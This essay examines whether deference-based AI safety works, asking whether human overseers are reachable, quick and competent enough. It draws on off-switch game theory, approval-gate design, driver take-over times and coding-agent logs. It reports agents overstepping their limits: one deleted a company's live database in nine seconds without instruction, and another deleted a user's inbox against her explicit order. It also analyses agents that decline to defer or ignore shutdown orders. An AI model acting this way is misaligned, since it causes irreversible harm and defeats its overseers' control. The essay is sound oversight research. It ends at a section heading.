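# Human availability, speed and competence as preconditions for deference-based AI safety

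## What does deference to humans require of the humans?

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps, which it chooses itself. It can edit files, send email, spend money and change other software, often for long stretches without further instruction. Deference is one proposal for making agents safe. A deferential agent asks a human to decide on a proposed action and accepts the decision, including a decision to switch the agent off.

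In a 1951 radio address, Alan Turing already spoke of people controlling intelligent machines by "turning off the power at strategic moments". The European Union's AI Act puts a version of this idea into law. It requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively and halt them with a stop button or something similar. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

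A capable agent might not defer to humans. A program with a fixed goal usually cannot achieve it after being switched off, so the goal gives the program a reason to work around the switch. Uncertainty about the goal can weaken that reason.

Suppose a company runs a software agent to cut its computing bill. At three in the morning, the agent finds a database that looks unused because no program has connected to it for sixty days. Deleting it saves $1,000 if it is unused and costs $50,000 if some part of the business still depends on it. The agent estimates a 99 per cent chance that it is unused. Deleting it at once is then worth $490 on average (99 per cent of $1,000, less 1 per cent of $50,000), and leaving it alone is worth nothing. Asking an engineer who knows the answer is worth $990 on average, because the deletion goes ahead only if the database is unused. If the agent's estimate were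 95 per cent, deleting at once would lose $1,550 on average, and asking would still gain $950.

So an agent that aims at whatever is good for the company, and is unsure what that is, does best to ask the engineer and leave them free to refuse. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, formalizes this reasoning. It is appealing as a safety property because the agent's own aim gives it a reason to keep the veto working, whereas a clever enough program might find a way around a veto that designers add as an extra rule. Designers also don't have to list every forbidden action beforehand, since the engineer can object to something nobody foresaw.

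All of this depends on having "an engineer who knows the answer". Carey and Everitt (2023) make this explicit in *Human Control*. They call an agent obedient if it shuts down whenever the human asks, and a human vigilant if she asks for shutdown whenever, on the information she has, letting the agent continue has a worse expected result than stopping it. They prove that if both conditions hold, and stopping the agent does no harm on average, the human can expect to be no worse off for having the agent. Without vigilance the proof fails, however obedient the agent is. Carey and Everitt therefore treat this kind of control as a joint property of an agent and a particular human. The same agent may be safe under one supervisor and unsafe under another who is less vigilant, perhaps because she is tired.

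### Four conditions

The message about the database helps only if it reaches someone who has the authority to refuse and the means to enforce that refusal. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make the more general point that people can intervene only if they understand enough to see that something is wrong and have enough control to do something about it.

The answer must also come before the point of no return, the moment after which a human decision can no longer prevent the harm. Response time is measured from the agent's request, or from the first sign of trouble if there is no request, to a human decision that takes effect. How much time people have depends heavily on the systems the agent acts through. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a coding agent working for PocketOS, a start-up that makes software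 for car rental firms, took nine seconds to delete the company's live database and the backups attached to it with a single command. Nobody had told it to delete anything. Railway, which hosted the database, says in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the interface the agent used carried out deletions at once, with no way to undo them. The same deletion through Railway's web dashboard would have waited 48 hours, during which the customer could have cancelled it.

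The same action could become irreversible within seconds or only after two days, depending on which route the agent used. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both routes, a fairly simple engineering change. It also eventually recovered the data, but that could not undo a 30-hour outage.

Even if the engineer is awake and has two days, she may have little attention to spare, because the message about the database is one of sixty that night. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents produce intermediate steps faster than users can properly review them. People who keep approving prompts just to let the work continue stop looking closely at what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. One remedy is to ask less often. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring approval for every irreversible action,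 such as deleting files, sending email or buying things, but generally not for reversible ones, such as reading files or searching the web. Under that rule, the engineer would rightly be asked about an immediate deletion, but how carefully she read the request would still depend on how many other irreversible actions needed her approval at the same time.

Besides time and a clear head, an engineer needs enough knowledge to judge the proposal. Perhaps a billing job reads the database once a quarter, which would explain the sixty days without activity. The engineer who wrote that job would refuse the deletion immediately. A colleague who has never heard of it would see only the inactivity that the agent found, and approve. Waiting for that approval adds very little, because the colleague is relying on the same evidence as the agent. The reviewer also needs to see the command itself. *From Language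 Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in the low-level command. For example, "Delete the unused copy" may be a good plan, but the command could contain the identifier of the live database.

A human must be reachable, quick and attentive to give a considered answer in time, and needs good judgement to give the right one. These requirements have different remedies. A second engineer on call makes an answer more likely, but the database is no safer if neither engineer knows about the billing job. Inattention is particularly hard to detect from outside. An exhausted engineer who approves everything still replies promptly, and her log for the night may look just like that of a colleague who read every request.

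### When the human acts

People use "human in the loop" for several different arrangements, and how much each of the four conditions matters depends largely on whether the human acts before, during or after the agent's work.

An approval gate is a point at which an agent must stop until a person approves or rejects its next action. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define such a gate by the fact that nothing happens without the human. An absent or slow engineer therefore delays the company's work but doesn't put its database at risk. The gate depends mainly on the person's attention and judgement, because they must decide on every action that needs approval, and any action they wrongly approve goes ahead. Baum and Laux argue that someone who clicks "approve" on every decision without real judgement is not an overseer, and *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*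 (2026) takes the same view of gates that people pass routinely. The gate also has to come before the action. If an agent does something irreversible before it asks, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls the result "notification rather than control".

An agent's timeout default is whether it acts or does not act when no answer comes in time. A small change of wording can reverse this default, so that the agent's message is no longer an approval gate. Suppose an agent asks an engineer for permission to delete a database. If she sleeps through the request, the database is still there in the morning. But if the agent had instead announced that it would delete the database at four o'clock unless she objected, the deletion would have gone ahead while she slept.

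Baum and Laux find the same break in an influential scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. At one level of the scale, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At the next, it gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux consider this a change in kind, though the scale treats it as one more increment of machine authority. The example of the sleeping engineer supports their view. However, whether acting or waiting is the safer default when the human doesn't respond depends on the case. Waiting does little harm if the database is merely idle, but if a disk is filling up and customers' orders will start to fail at four, waiting does damage too.

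When a person oversees an agent by watching it and interrupting when necessary, the agent acts without waiting for approval, and the person's reachability and speed matter most. The person also has to notice trouble unprompted, because the agent sends no request for approval. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had an open-source agent called OpenClaw go through her email. She told it to suggest what to delete but to delete nothing until she agreed. It started deleting anyway, and she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer (SmarterArticles, *AI Agents Overstep One in Five*, 2026). Yue was awake, could see what was happening and knew it was wrong, but she had no working control within reach.

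Yue had asked for an approval gate, but it existed only as a sentence in the agent's instructions. That sentence appears to have dropped out of the model's context as it processed a large inbox, which left interrupting the agent as her only means of control.

Some actions happen too fast for a person to interrupt. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car's emergency braking, and the nine seconds at PocketOS left hardly more time to intervene. Even where a person could in principle keep up, Carey and Everitt concede that constant supervision may be impractical.

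A person can also act after the event, by switching the agent off, repairing what it broke and changing how it works. The engineer who comes in at nine can read the log, find the deletion and reverse it, if it is still reversible. Success therefore depends mostly on when the damage becomes permanent. A morning check may well be enough if deletions are delayed by 48 hours, but if they are immediate it can't save this database, though it may save the next one. Gardhouse and colleagues raise two general difficulties. A rollback needs a well-defined safe state to return to, and an agent that takes irreversible actions may leave none. An automatic kill-switch needs someone to have specified in advance which events should trigger it, which is hard when the agent works in unfamiliar situations. Someone also needs the judgement to notice that a database is missing, trace the cause and work out how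 to restore the data.

### Refusing instead of asking

Instead of asking a person when it is uncertain, a system can refuse automatically. A guardrail, which is a separate program from the agent proposing an action, blocks the action when it estimates that the probability of harm exceeds a set limit. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes this role for a "Scientist AI", a system that would estimate how likely things are without pursuing goals in the world. Suppose a guardrail with a limit of 0.1 per cent checks the deletion and also estimates a 1 per cent chance that the database is in use. It blocks the deletion without waking anyone. Over a hundred such nights, the company forgoes $99,000 in savings to avoid a single $50,000 loss, which is a bad trade unless avoiding that loss matters more to the company than the dollar amount suggests.

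The decision to block, then, no longer seems to depend on whether the engineer is reachable, quick or attentive. But somebody still had to choose the limit of one in a thousand and decide what counts as harm. An employee with a good reason to delete the database will also look for a person who can overrule the guardrail, perhaps also at three in the morning. Which of the four conditions still apply when refusal is automated?

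## What happens to the case for deference when the human is late, absent or mistaken?

The case for asking the engineer before deleting a database rests on a small mathematical model in which she answers every question immediately and correctly. The model is simple enough that we can relax each assumption and work out what the agent would do.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* has two players, an agent and a human, and lasts for a single decision. The agent is considering one action, a, which is worth some amount U to the human, possibly negative. The human knows U, while the agent has only a set of possible values and a probability for each. Both players want whatever is best for the human.

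The agent moves first. It can carry out action a without giving the human a chance to object, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off (s), which is worth zero. Or it can propose a to the human and wait (w(a)). The human then either switches it off or lets it go ahead.

| Agent's move | Human switches the agent off | Human lets it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| w(a): propose and wait | 0 | U |
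| a: act without asking | U | U |
| s: switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The agent's incentive to ask, written Δ, is the expected value of w(a) minus the expected value of the better of the other two moves. Theorem 1 concerns a rational human, meaning one who lets a go ahead if U is zero or more and otherwise switches the agent off. With such a human, Δ is never negative, and it is greater than zero whenever the agent thinks that U could turn out either positive or negative. The exact amount is

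Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] × Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × Pr(U < 0)}

The first quantity in the braces is the average benefit of the action if it is good, multiplied by the probability that it is good. The second is the average harm if it is bad, multiplied by the probability that it is bad.

The proof compares asking with what the agent would otherwise do. If the agent would otherwise act, asking changes the outcome only if the human refuses. She refuses only harmful actions, so the gain is the harm avoided. If the agent would otherwise switch itself off, asking changes the outcome only if she approves, and the gain is a benefit the agent would have missed. Asking can't cause a loss in either case, however confident the agent is, so long as it isn't certain.

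In the database example, suppose that this time deleting a database still in use costs $10,000. In units of $100, deletion is worth +10 with probability 0.95 and −100 with probability 0.05, so acting alone is worth 4.5 on average (9.5 less 5). Asking is worth 9.5 if the engineer stops every harmful deletion and no others. The difference, L = 5, is the average harm that a prompt, perfect human prevents.

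Two assumptions are easy to miss in the table. Waiting and then going ahead pays U, exactly as much as acting at once, so waiting is free. The human also always answers, because the game has no outcome in which the agent asks and hears nothing. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, keep feedback free in their own version of the game, but they note that the original results depend on it, as Freedman and Gleave showed in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (2022). (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider framework behind the game. In it, a machine helps a human whose goals it has to work out.)

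### When the human makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not expect real people to be perfectly rational. They argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board should not offer the child a way to switch it off. The car should clearly drive safely to the school, and the toddler could hardly recognise a fault in the driving, let alone respond to it sensibly. The car would therefore learn almost nothing from the child's decision, and obeying it could be dangerous.

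Theorem 2 covers humans anywhere between the toddler and the perfect engineer. Let π(U) be the probability that the human lets an action of value U go ahead, and suppose that the agent's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². Then

Δ = σ²E[π̇] − |μ|Pr(C)

The variance σ² measures how unsure the agent is. π̇ is the slope of π, or how much more likely the human is to approve if the action is slightly better. E[π̇] is the average of that slope over the values the agent considers possible, and roughly measures how well the human's decisions track her own interests. |μ| is the size, ignoring sign, of the value the agent expects from acting, so it is large when the agent strongly favours either acting or switching itself off. C is the event that the human overrules the agent's best guess. The product |μ|Pr(C) is what the agent would expect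 to lose if it were overruled at random, for example by lightning striking the switch.

So asking helps if the agent is unsure enough and the human's decisions depend closely enough on the action's value. An engineer who tosses a coin has a slope of zero and overrules the agent half the time, so asking her loses half of |μ|. An engineer who approves everything also has a slope of zero, but she never overrules an agent that would have acted without asking, so asking her gains and loses nothing.

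*The Off-Switch Game* models human error by giving the probability that the human approves an action worth U as π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means a more error-prone human. Under this formula, mistakes are common when little is at stake and rare when a lot is. With β at 10, the human wrongly approves an action worth −10 about 27 per cent of the time, but an action worth −100 only about once in 22,000 times. The formula may fairly describe someone choosing between two nearly equal options, but it doesn't describe a colleague who has never heard of the quarterly billing job and can't tell a disastrous deletion from a harmless one.

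Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) argue in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* that it is often unnatural to assume normally distributed beliefs and this pattern of error. In the database example, replacing the agent's beliefs with a normal distribution of the same mean and variance would raise the estimated chance of harm from 5 to 43 per cent, and the estimated value of a perfect engineer from 5 to about 7.5.

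Wängberg and colleagues allow any beliefs and any pattern of human error. They replace the human who sometimes errs with a perfectly rational one who, with some probability, wants what is good for her and otherwise wants the exact opposite. This turns the problem into a standard game between rational players, in which the agent's best move depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each case.

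Acting without asking is better if the good actions that the human would wrongly stop are worth more, on average, than the harm she would prevent. In the database example, let k be the share of harmful proposals that the reviewer stops and f the share of good proposals that she stops by mistake. On average, she prevents harm worth 5k and loses benefits worth 9.5f. If she catches 80 per cent of harmful deletions, she is worth asking unless she also blocks more than 42 per cent of good ones. If she catches only 13.6 per cent, she is worth asking only if she blocks no more than about 7 per cent of good ones.

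Wängberg and colleagues count slowness among the causes of human error, citing millisecond stock trading, where people cannot process the data fast enough. But in their model a slow human still answers, only less reliably. In practice, an agent may have to act or give up before it gets an answer. Silence then has the same effect as approving everything if the agent acts by default when time runs out, or refusing everything if it does not.

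### When the answer is late or never comes

The database example can be extended to include silence and the loss caused by waiting. The calculations below are illustrative and don't come from any of these papers. Let p be the probability that the engineer's decision arrives before the agent must act or give up. Let c be the loss from waiting, such as the engineer's lost sleep or another night's bill for the database. Assume that she never stops a good deletion, that she is equally likely to answer in time whether the deletion is good or bad, and that asking causes the loss c whether or not she answers. The agent knows all of these numbers.

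Suppose the agent deletes the database if it hears nothing. Asking then improves the outcome only if the deletion is harmful, the engineer answers in time and she recognises the harm. The average gain from asking, compared with acting alone, is

pkL − c

Now suppose the agent leaves the database alone if it hears nothing. Each time the engineer fails to answer, it forgoes the 4.5 that acting alone would have been worth on average. The gain from asking is then

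pkL − (1 − p) × 4.5 − c

The table gives both gains before subtracting c, the loss from waiting, along with the number of harmful deletions that would go through per 1,000 cases. An agent that never asked would make 50 such deletions. Researchers measured the catch rate of 0.136 in an experiment with human approvers.

| p | k | Gain, acts on timeout | Gain, does not act on timeout | Harmful deletions, acts on timeout | Harmful deletions, does not act on timeout |
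|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 4.05 | 3.60 | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.50 | 0.25 | 25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | −1.00 | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 0.136 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 43.2 | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.136 | 0.34 | −1.91 | 46.6 | 21.6 |

Because p (the chance of a timely answer) and k (the chance of catching a harmful action) multiply, a low value of either limits the benefit of raising the other. If an engineer always answers at once but catches only 13.6 per cent of harmful deletions, asking her is worth $68 a request. If waking her costs $100, the agent does better on average by not asking. Putting a second engineer on call to raise p wouldn't help, because p is already 1.

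In the product, p depends on whether a person is reachable and quick, and k on whether she is attentive and knows enough. If these four conditions each held 80 per cent of the time, independently of one another, an agent that acts on timeout would gain about 2.05 from asking, or 41 per cent of what it would gain from asking a perfect human. The conditions probably aren't independent, though. An engineer who hurries to beat a deadline answers in time more often but reads less carefully, so a shorter deadline might raise p and lower k, or lower both.

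If the agent does not act on timeout, it loses the good deletions that the human doesn't approve in time. Even a perfect reviewer therefore has to answer in time in more than 47 per cent of cases before asking is worth more than acting alone. However, this default prevents more harm than acting on timeout whenever some answers fail to arrive. With p and k both at 0.5, it lets through 12.5 harmful deletions per 1,000, against 37.5 for an agent that acts on timeout and 50 for one that never asks. But it also gives up half of the good deletions, which makes the average result worse by 1 than if the agent had never asked. An agent that maximises expected value and can choose whether to ask would therefore not ask, and four times as many harmful deletions would go through as with this default.

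### Reasons not to defer even when asking is free

Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an agent may decline to defer even when the human always answers and asking takes no time or resources. One reason is that the agent may not value what it would learn. The off-switch game relies on the same reasoning as I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that information never leaves a decision-maker worse off on average if it takes no time or resources to obtain. But the theorem assumes that the decision-maker maximises expected utility and is certain to revise its beliefs exactly as the rules of probability require.

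Designers may prefer an agent that violates the first assumption by giving special attention to the worst possible outcomes. Such an agent sometimes has reason to avoid information, because evidence can mislead. The second assumption may be impossible to meet, because revising beliefs exactly is computationally intractable in general. A sophisticated agent would presumably also realise that its own updating could go wrong.

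Neth's other reason is that the human's answer may not reflect what she wants. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers correctly, asking is worth 40.5, because nine times out of ten she approves a booking that is worth 45 on average. But if she is equally likely to err whether the right answer is yes or no, and her error rate is above about 1.2 per cent, Rob does better to book without asking.

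The threshold is so low because stopping every bad booking would save only 0.5 on average, while stopping every good one would lose 40.5. The same calculation for the database, where the figures are 5 and 9.5, gives a threshold of about 34 per cent. How reliable a human has to be therefore depends heavily on what the agent already believes and how bad the harm would be.

Neth also separates learning from deferring, which means doing what Alice says. If Rob could hear her answer and then decide for itself, asking for free would never make the expected result worse. But at an error rate of 2 per cent, Rob would book the hotel whatever she said. An agent of this kind might keep consulting people even though their answers made no difference, and nobody could tell this from a log of its requests until somebody said no.

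### The Oversight Game

The agent in the off-switch game faces one decision, whereas the agent in *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) must decide at every step of a longer task whether to ask the human, and is penalized for asking.

An already trained agent proposes an action at each step. A control layer around it chooses either "play", which means acting without review, or "ask", while the human simultaneously chooses either "trust" or "oversee". The human can replace the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the human oversees. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead. An agent that asks while the human trusts is in the same position as the database agent that gets no reply and acts on timeout.

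In Overman and Bayati's model, the human and the agent move simultaneously because people cannot always monitor every decision in real time. They also deliberately give the human no way to override an agent that acts without asking. The model is meant for settings where forcing an intervention would be impractical or impossible, so safety depends on whether the agent chooses to ask.

Under their Theorem 1, if an agent benefits from switching from asking to playing at some step, the switch cannot make the human worse off. The theorem assumes the game is a "Markov potential game", in which one shared function captures what either player gains or loses by changing its own behaviour. It also makes an "ask-burden" assumption, that any part of the human's result left out of the shared function does not get worse when the agent asks less often.

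Giving both players the same reward satisfies both assumptions, but it makes the theorem almost trivial, since whatever is better for the agent is then better for the human by definition. The hard part is giving a real agent a reward that matches a real person's interests. Overman and Bayati allow for a mismatch. If each player's reward differs from a common reward by at most κ per step, the switch can leave the human worse off by up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is a discount factor that sets how much later steps count. When γ is 0.99, this limit is 400κ, so even a small mismatch could matter over a long task.

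Theorem 2 uses a shared reward that penalises unsafe actions, asking and overseeing. If at least one pair of strategies, one for each player, prevents all unsafe actions, then one such pair needs the least oversight. In that pair, neither player can reduce the remaining penalties by changing strategy alone without giving up safety. Designers must be able to specify which actions are unsafe, and oversight has to turn dangerous proposals into safe actions wherever the agent cannot avoid them itself. If the human sometimes approves a harmful action by mistake, there may be no safe pair.

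Tong (2026) points out in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* that the Oversight Game contains no uncertainty about what the human wants. Its agent asks because unsafe actions carry a penalty, whereas the agent in the off-switch game has a different motive.

Overman and Bayati tested their approach on 144 tasks adapted from ToolEmu, a collection of scenarios in which an AI assistant uses tools such as email and payment services. In one task, a user hosting a party asks the assistant to give smart-lock access to everyone invited by email. The user gives a starting time but no end, so the guests might keep their access to the house indefinitely. Under the researchers' scoring, an assistant that never asked during this task would average −32, and one that asked at every step would average about −18.

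Two versions of a language model with about 30 billion parameters played the agent and the human. Each learned separately from the shared reward on 114 of the tasks. Over ten training runs, the average score on the other 30 tasks rose from about −20 to +8.4. The agent learned to ask at about 99 per cent of risky steps and 3.9 per cent of safe ones, although in one run it asked at 19.3 per cent of safe steps. The model playing the human learned to oversee at 99.8 per cent of risky steps and 2.7 per cent of safe ones.

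The two models learned to choose the same moments for review without communicating, which is a good result for coordination. But the experiment didn't test a human who is late, absent or mistaken. The "human" was always available, and whenever the agent asked and the human oversaw at a risky step, the rules of the simulation guaranteed a safe result. In the notation of the database example, p was 1, and k was 1 whenever the human chose to look. Overman and Bayati leave tests with real overseers to future work.

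A simpler simulation, in which an agent crosses a grid containing lava, gives some idea of what happens when oversight becomes burdensome for the human. The researchers set the penalty for overseeing at ten times the penalty for asking. The agent learned to ask at about 40 per cent of steps, while the simulated human oversaw at about 32 per cent, so some requests got no review. The pair still learned to avoid the lava completely.

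### Is an agent safe if it weighs the cost of asking?

*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* describes a household robot that asks whether it should shut off each time it is about to pick up a mug, rinse a plate or touch a couch cushion. The robot would probably never do anything its owner objected to, but it would need so much attention that it would be practically useless. Gleave prefers an agent that asks only when it is uncertain, so long as its uncertainty is calibrated, meaning that things it considers 5 per cent likely happen about 5 per cent of the time. On this view, an agent that doesn't ask because the answer would come too slowly, be too unreliable or demand too much of the human is behaving as it should under the theory.

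This is a good defence of the claim that the agent acts optimally given its beliefs. If the agent is right about p, k, c and the chance of harm, the company should also want it to skip a question when the drawbacks of asking outweigh the benefits. But deference was supposed to protect people when the agent is wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) treats this as a basic requirement, arguing that designers should expect errors in a first version of an advanced system and want it to accept human redirection despite those errors.

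The original game offers much of this protection. Suppose that deleting the database has a 5 per cent chance of causing harm, but the agent puts it at 0.5 per cent. If the human is perfect and waiting has no penalty, the overconfident agent still asks, because it still expects to gain something. If waiting lowers the payoff by 1, the agent deletes the database without asking, because it expects asking to save only 0.5. Asking would actually have produced a net gain of 4 on average. The engineer was awake and would have given the right answer immediately, but the agent didn't ask her because it underestimated the risk.

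A mistake about the engineer can do the same. An agent that is very confident in its plan will tend to treat her refusal as a slip, and so see little point in asking her. Neth accepts that not deferring can be rational for an agent with sensible starting beliefs. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers would not have to write down human preferences correctly. Giving an agent the right starting beliefs about those preferences is presumably just as hard, and if human answers can be wrong, whether the agent can be switched off depends on those beliefs. The agent may still have an incentive to hear the answer before ignoring it, which Neth calls "cold comfort".

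Making the agent less sure of itself is only a partial remedy. *The Off-Switch Game* shows that when a designer exaggerates the agent's uncertainty, the agent becomes more willing to ask but produces less value, and the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. That lost value would give a company a commercial reason to reduce the exaggeration.

Freedman and Gleave are somewhat more hopeful about how deference fails. In one of their examples, an agent with 100 rounds to play ignores an order to shut off in the first round because another action might prove valuable in the remaining 99. It still doesn't take the action the human rejected, and letting her say "wait" as well as "shut off" removes its reason to disobey. More generally, they find that their non-deferential agents tend to pause or act cautiously. An agent that skips questions to save time may also still stop if told to.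 But somebody then has to notice the problem and give the order without being asked, and at PocketOS there were only nine seconds to do so.

Designers could instead stop the agent from weighing deference against the time and money it takes to ask. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives an agent separate values for deference, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, having little impact and doing its task, and ranks them so that success at the task cannot outweigh deference. Such an agent would not skip a question just because the engineer was slow or her time was expensive. This ranking removes the agent's motive for avoiding her but does not improve her answers. If she always replied in time and caught 13.6 per cent of harmful deletions, an agent that asked before every deletion and always obeyed would still make 43 harmful deletions in every 1,000 cases,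 compared with 50 if it never asked.

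## How quickly can people step in, and what happens where that is too slow?

Whether an engineer answers in time depends on how quickly she responds and how long she has before the outcome can no longer be changed. The best evidence on human response times comes from driving, because researchers have timed drivers far more thoroughly than people who supervise software agents. Logs from coding agents show how much an agent can do before someone responds.

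### From the alarm to the decision

When an agent's message arrives at three in the morning, the engineer first has to wake up and notice it. She then has to regain the context: which database this is, what the agent was supposed to be doing and what else might be using the data. Then she has to decide what to do, open her laptop, log in and find the control that stops the agent.

An engineer who was already watching the agent knows the context and has the console open, so she has to do little more than decide and press a key. Someone called in without that context has to go through every stage of the response and can get stuck at any of them.

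Summer Yue's email agent started deleting messages without her agreement, and she couldn't stop it by messaging it. The same workflow had run for weeks in a test inbox (Goldman, 2026), so she had little reason to expect trouble. She could easily notice the deletions because the agent posted its commands to a chat. A screenshot described by Willison (2026) includes a command to trash everything in the inbox older than 15 February, except messages on a list to keep. It also shows Yue asking the agent what was going on and whether it could describe what it was doing, so she was trying to find out what was happening from the program she needed to stop. According to Goldman, the agent deleted the entire inbox.

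### How long drivers take

Some cars drive themselves until they reach a situation they can't handle, then ask the driver to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long this takes. Take-over time runs from the request, or from the appearance of a hazard if there is no request, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. In that time the driver has to notice the signal, understand the situation, choose a response, and get hands and feet back to the controls.

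The studies had 4,556 participants and yielded 520 average take-over times, one for each group and condition. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, but they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, and they apparently took longer because they had more time. Across all the studies, drivers took 2.25 seconds on average in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in situations with little urgency. A driver who responds slowly may therefore have been able to respond faster.

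Comparisons within the same study give a better idea of what slows people down.

| Condition | Change in average take-over time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic on the road | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task, such as watching a film | +0.29 s |
| Able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| Second take-over instead of the first | −1.00 s |
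| Signal by sound or vibration instead of by sight only | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and type of signal each rest on five or fewer studies. Still, the pattern fits the idea that people respond faster when they are already engaged than when they are called on unprepared. A driver holding a phone has to put it down before she can steer, and one whose eyes were closed has to find out what is on the road. A driver who took over ten minutes earlier already knows what the signal means and how to respond.

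For safety, the slowest responses matter more than the average. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) warns that individual drivers could have taken much longer than average to take over, and that collisions are the outliers. Response times also tended to vary more in conditions where drivers were slower on average (the correlation between the mean and the standard deviation was 0.82).

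Many drivers can respond too late even when the average response time is within the limit. As an invented example, suppose that drivers have seven seconds to take over, and that their response times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. If the mean is 3 seconds and the standard deviation is 1.5 seconds, about 2 per cent of drivers are too late. If a distraction doubles both the mean and the standard deviation, about 29 per cent are too late, but a designer who tested only the average would still pass the system because the mean is 6 seconds.

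These studies also measured how soon drivers acted, but not how well. A driver can hit the brake before she understands what is happening behind her. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review of eleven studies in which drivers given more time took over more slowly but better. According to that review, less than seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver.

All of these people were in the driver's seat, and nearly all were in a simulator and knew they were in an experiment. An engineer asleep at home could not step in within a few seconds.

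### What an agent does in the meantime

The nearest equivalent for software is *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), which analysed about 4,300 sessions where 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex for everyday work. When it was their turn to write, developers took a median of 1.4 minutes to send the next message, and one wait in ten lasted longer than 20.6 minutes. These waits don't measure how fast people answer urgent requests, because the developers weren't responding to alarms and the waits include reading, typing and presumably breaks. But if people answered approval requests at the same pace, about one in ten would expire unanswered under a 20-minute limit.

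The agents completed a developer's request in 4.3 minutes on average, using 10.8 tool calls (single actions such as reading a file or running a command), or about one every 24 seconds. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports a similar average number of actions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, where each user message set off around ten, and sometimes more than a hundred.

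The model often works much faster than its average pace. A typical step, in which it decides what to do next and does it, took about five seconds in Zhu and colleagues' logs. The 4 per cent of tool calls that ran for more than a minute took up 85 per cent of all tool time, which raised the average time per step.

Judging by the logs, people also rarely approved individual actions. For most Codex calls, Zhu and colleagues could separate each command's running time from the delay around it, which would include any wait for approval. In 90 per cent of these calls, the delay was no more than about a quarter of a second. Nobody can read and approve a command that quickly, so at least these calls must have gone ahead without a fresh human decision.

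Agents can go faster still. Anthropic reports that a hacking campaign using Claude made thousands of requests at its peak, often several per second. The people behind the campaign stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points. At the slow end, the agent in Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* made 1,129 tool calls while running a small app business for 24 hours, or one every 77 seconds. The table shows what each pace would mean if a person took five minutes to respond and the agent kept working.

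| Pace | Actions in five minutes |
|---|---|
| One every 77 seconds (Bottleneck Labs, average over a day) | 4 |
| One every 24 seconds (Zhu and colleagues, average) | 13 |
| One every 5 seconds (Zhu and colleagues, typical step) | 60 |
| One every 2 seconds (illustration) | 150 |
| Two per second (illustration of "several per second") | 600 |

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code worked for a median of about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. To interrupt a typical stretch of work, a user has to notice the problem and react within that time. The 99.9th percentile length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9 per cent of stretches, compared with 5 per cent for new users.

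These figures cover interactive sessions, where a user is at least nominally present. People also leave agents to work for much longer. Udinmwen (September 2026) reported in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* that Claude had turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable code in 11 days, with limited human guidance.

Such running times differ from the "time horizon" that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates for each model. A model with a five-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person five hours, though the model itself may finish in a fraction of that. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at nearly five hours, while only one stretch of work in a thousand in Claude Code lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Newer models have much longer horizons, but a horizon measures the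 difficulty of a task, and someone planning supervision needs to know how many minutes will pass before the agent does something irreversible.

### Work that can wait and work that can't

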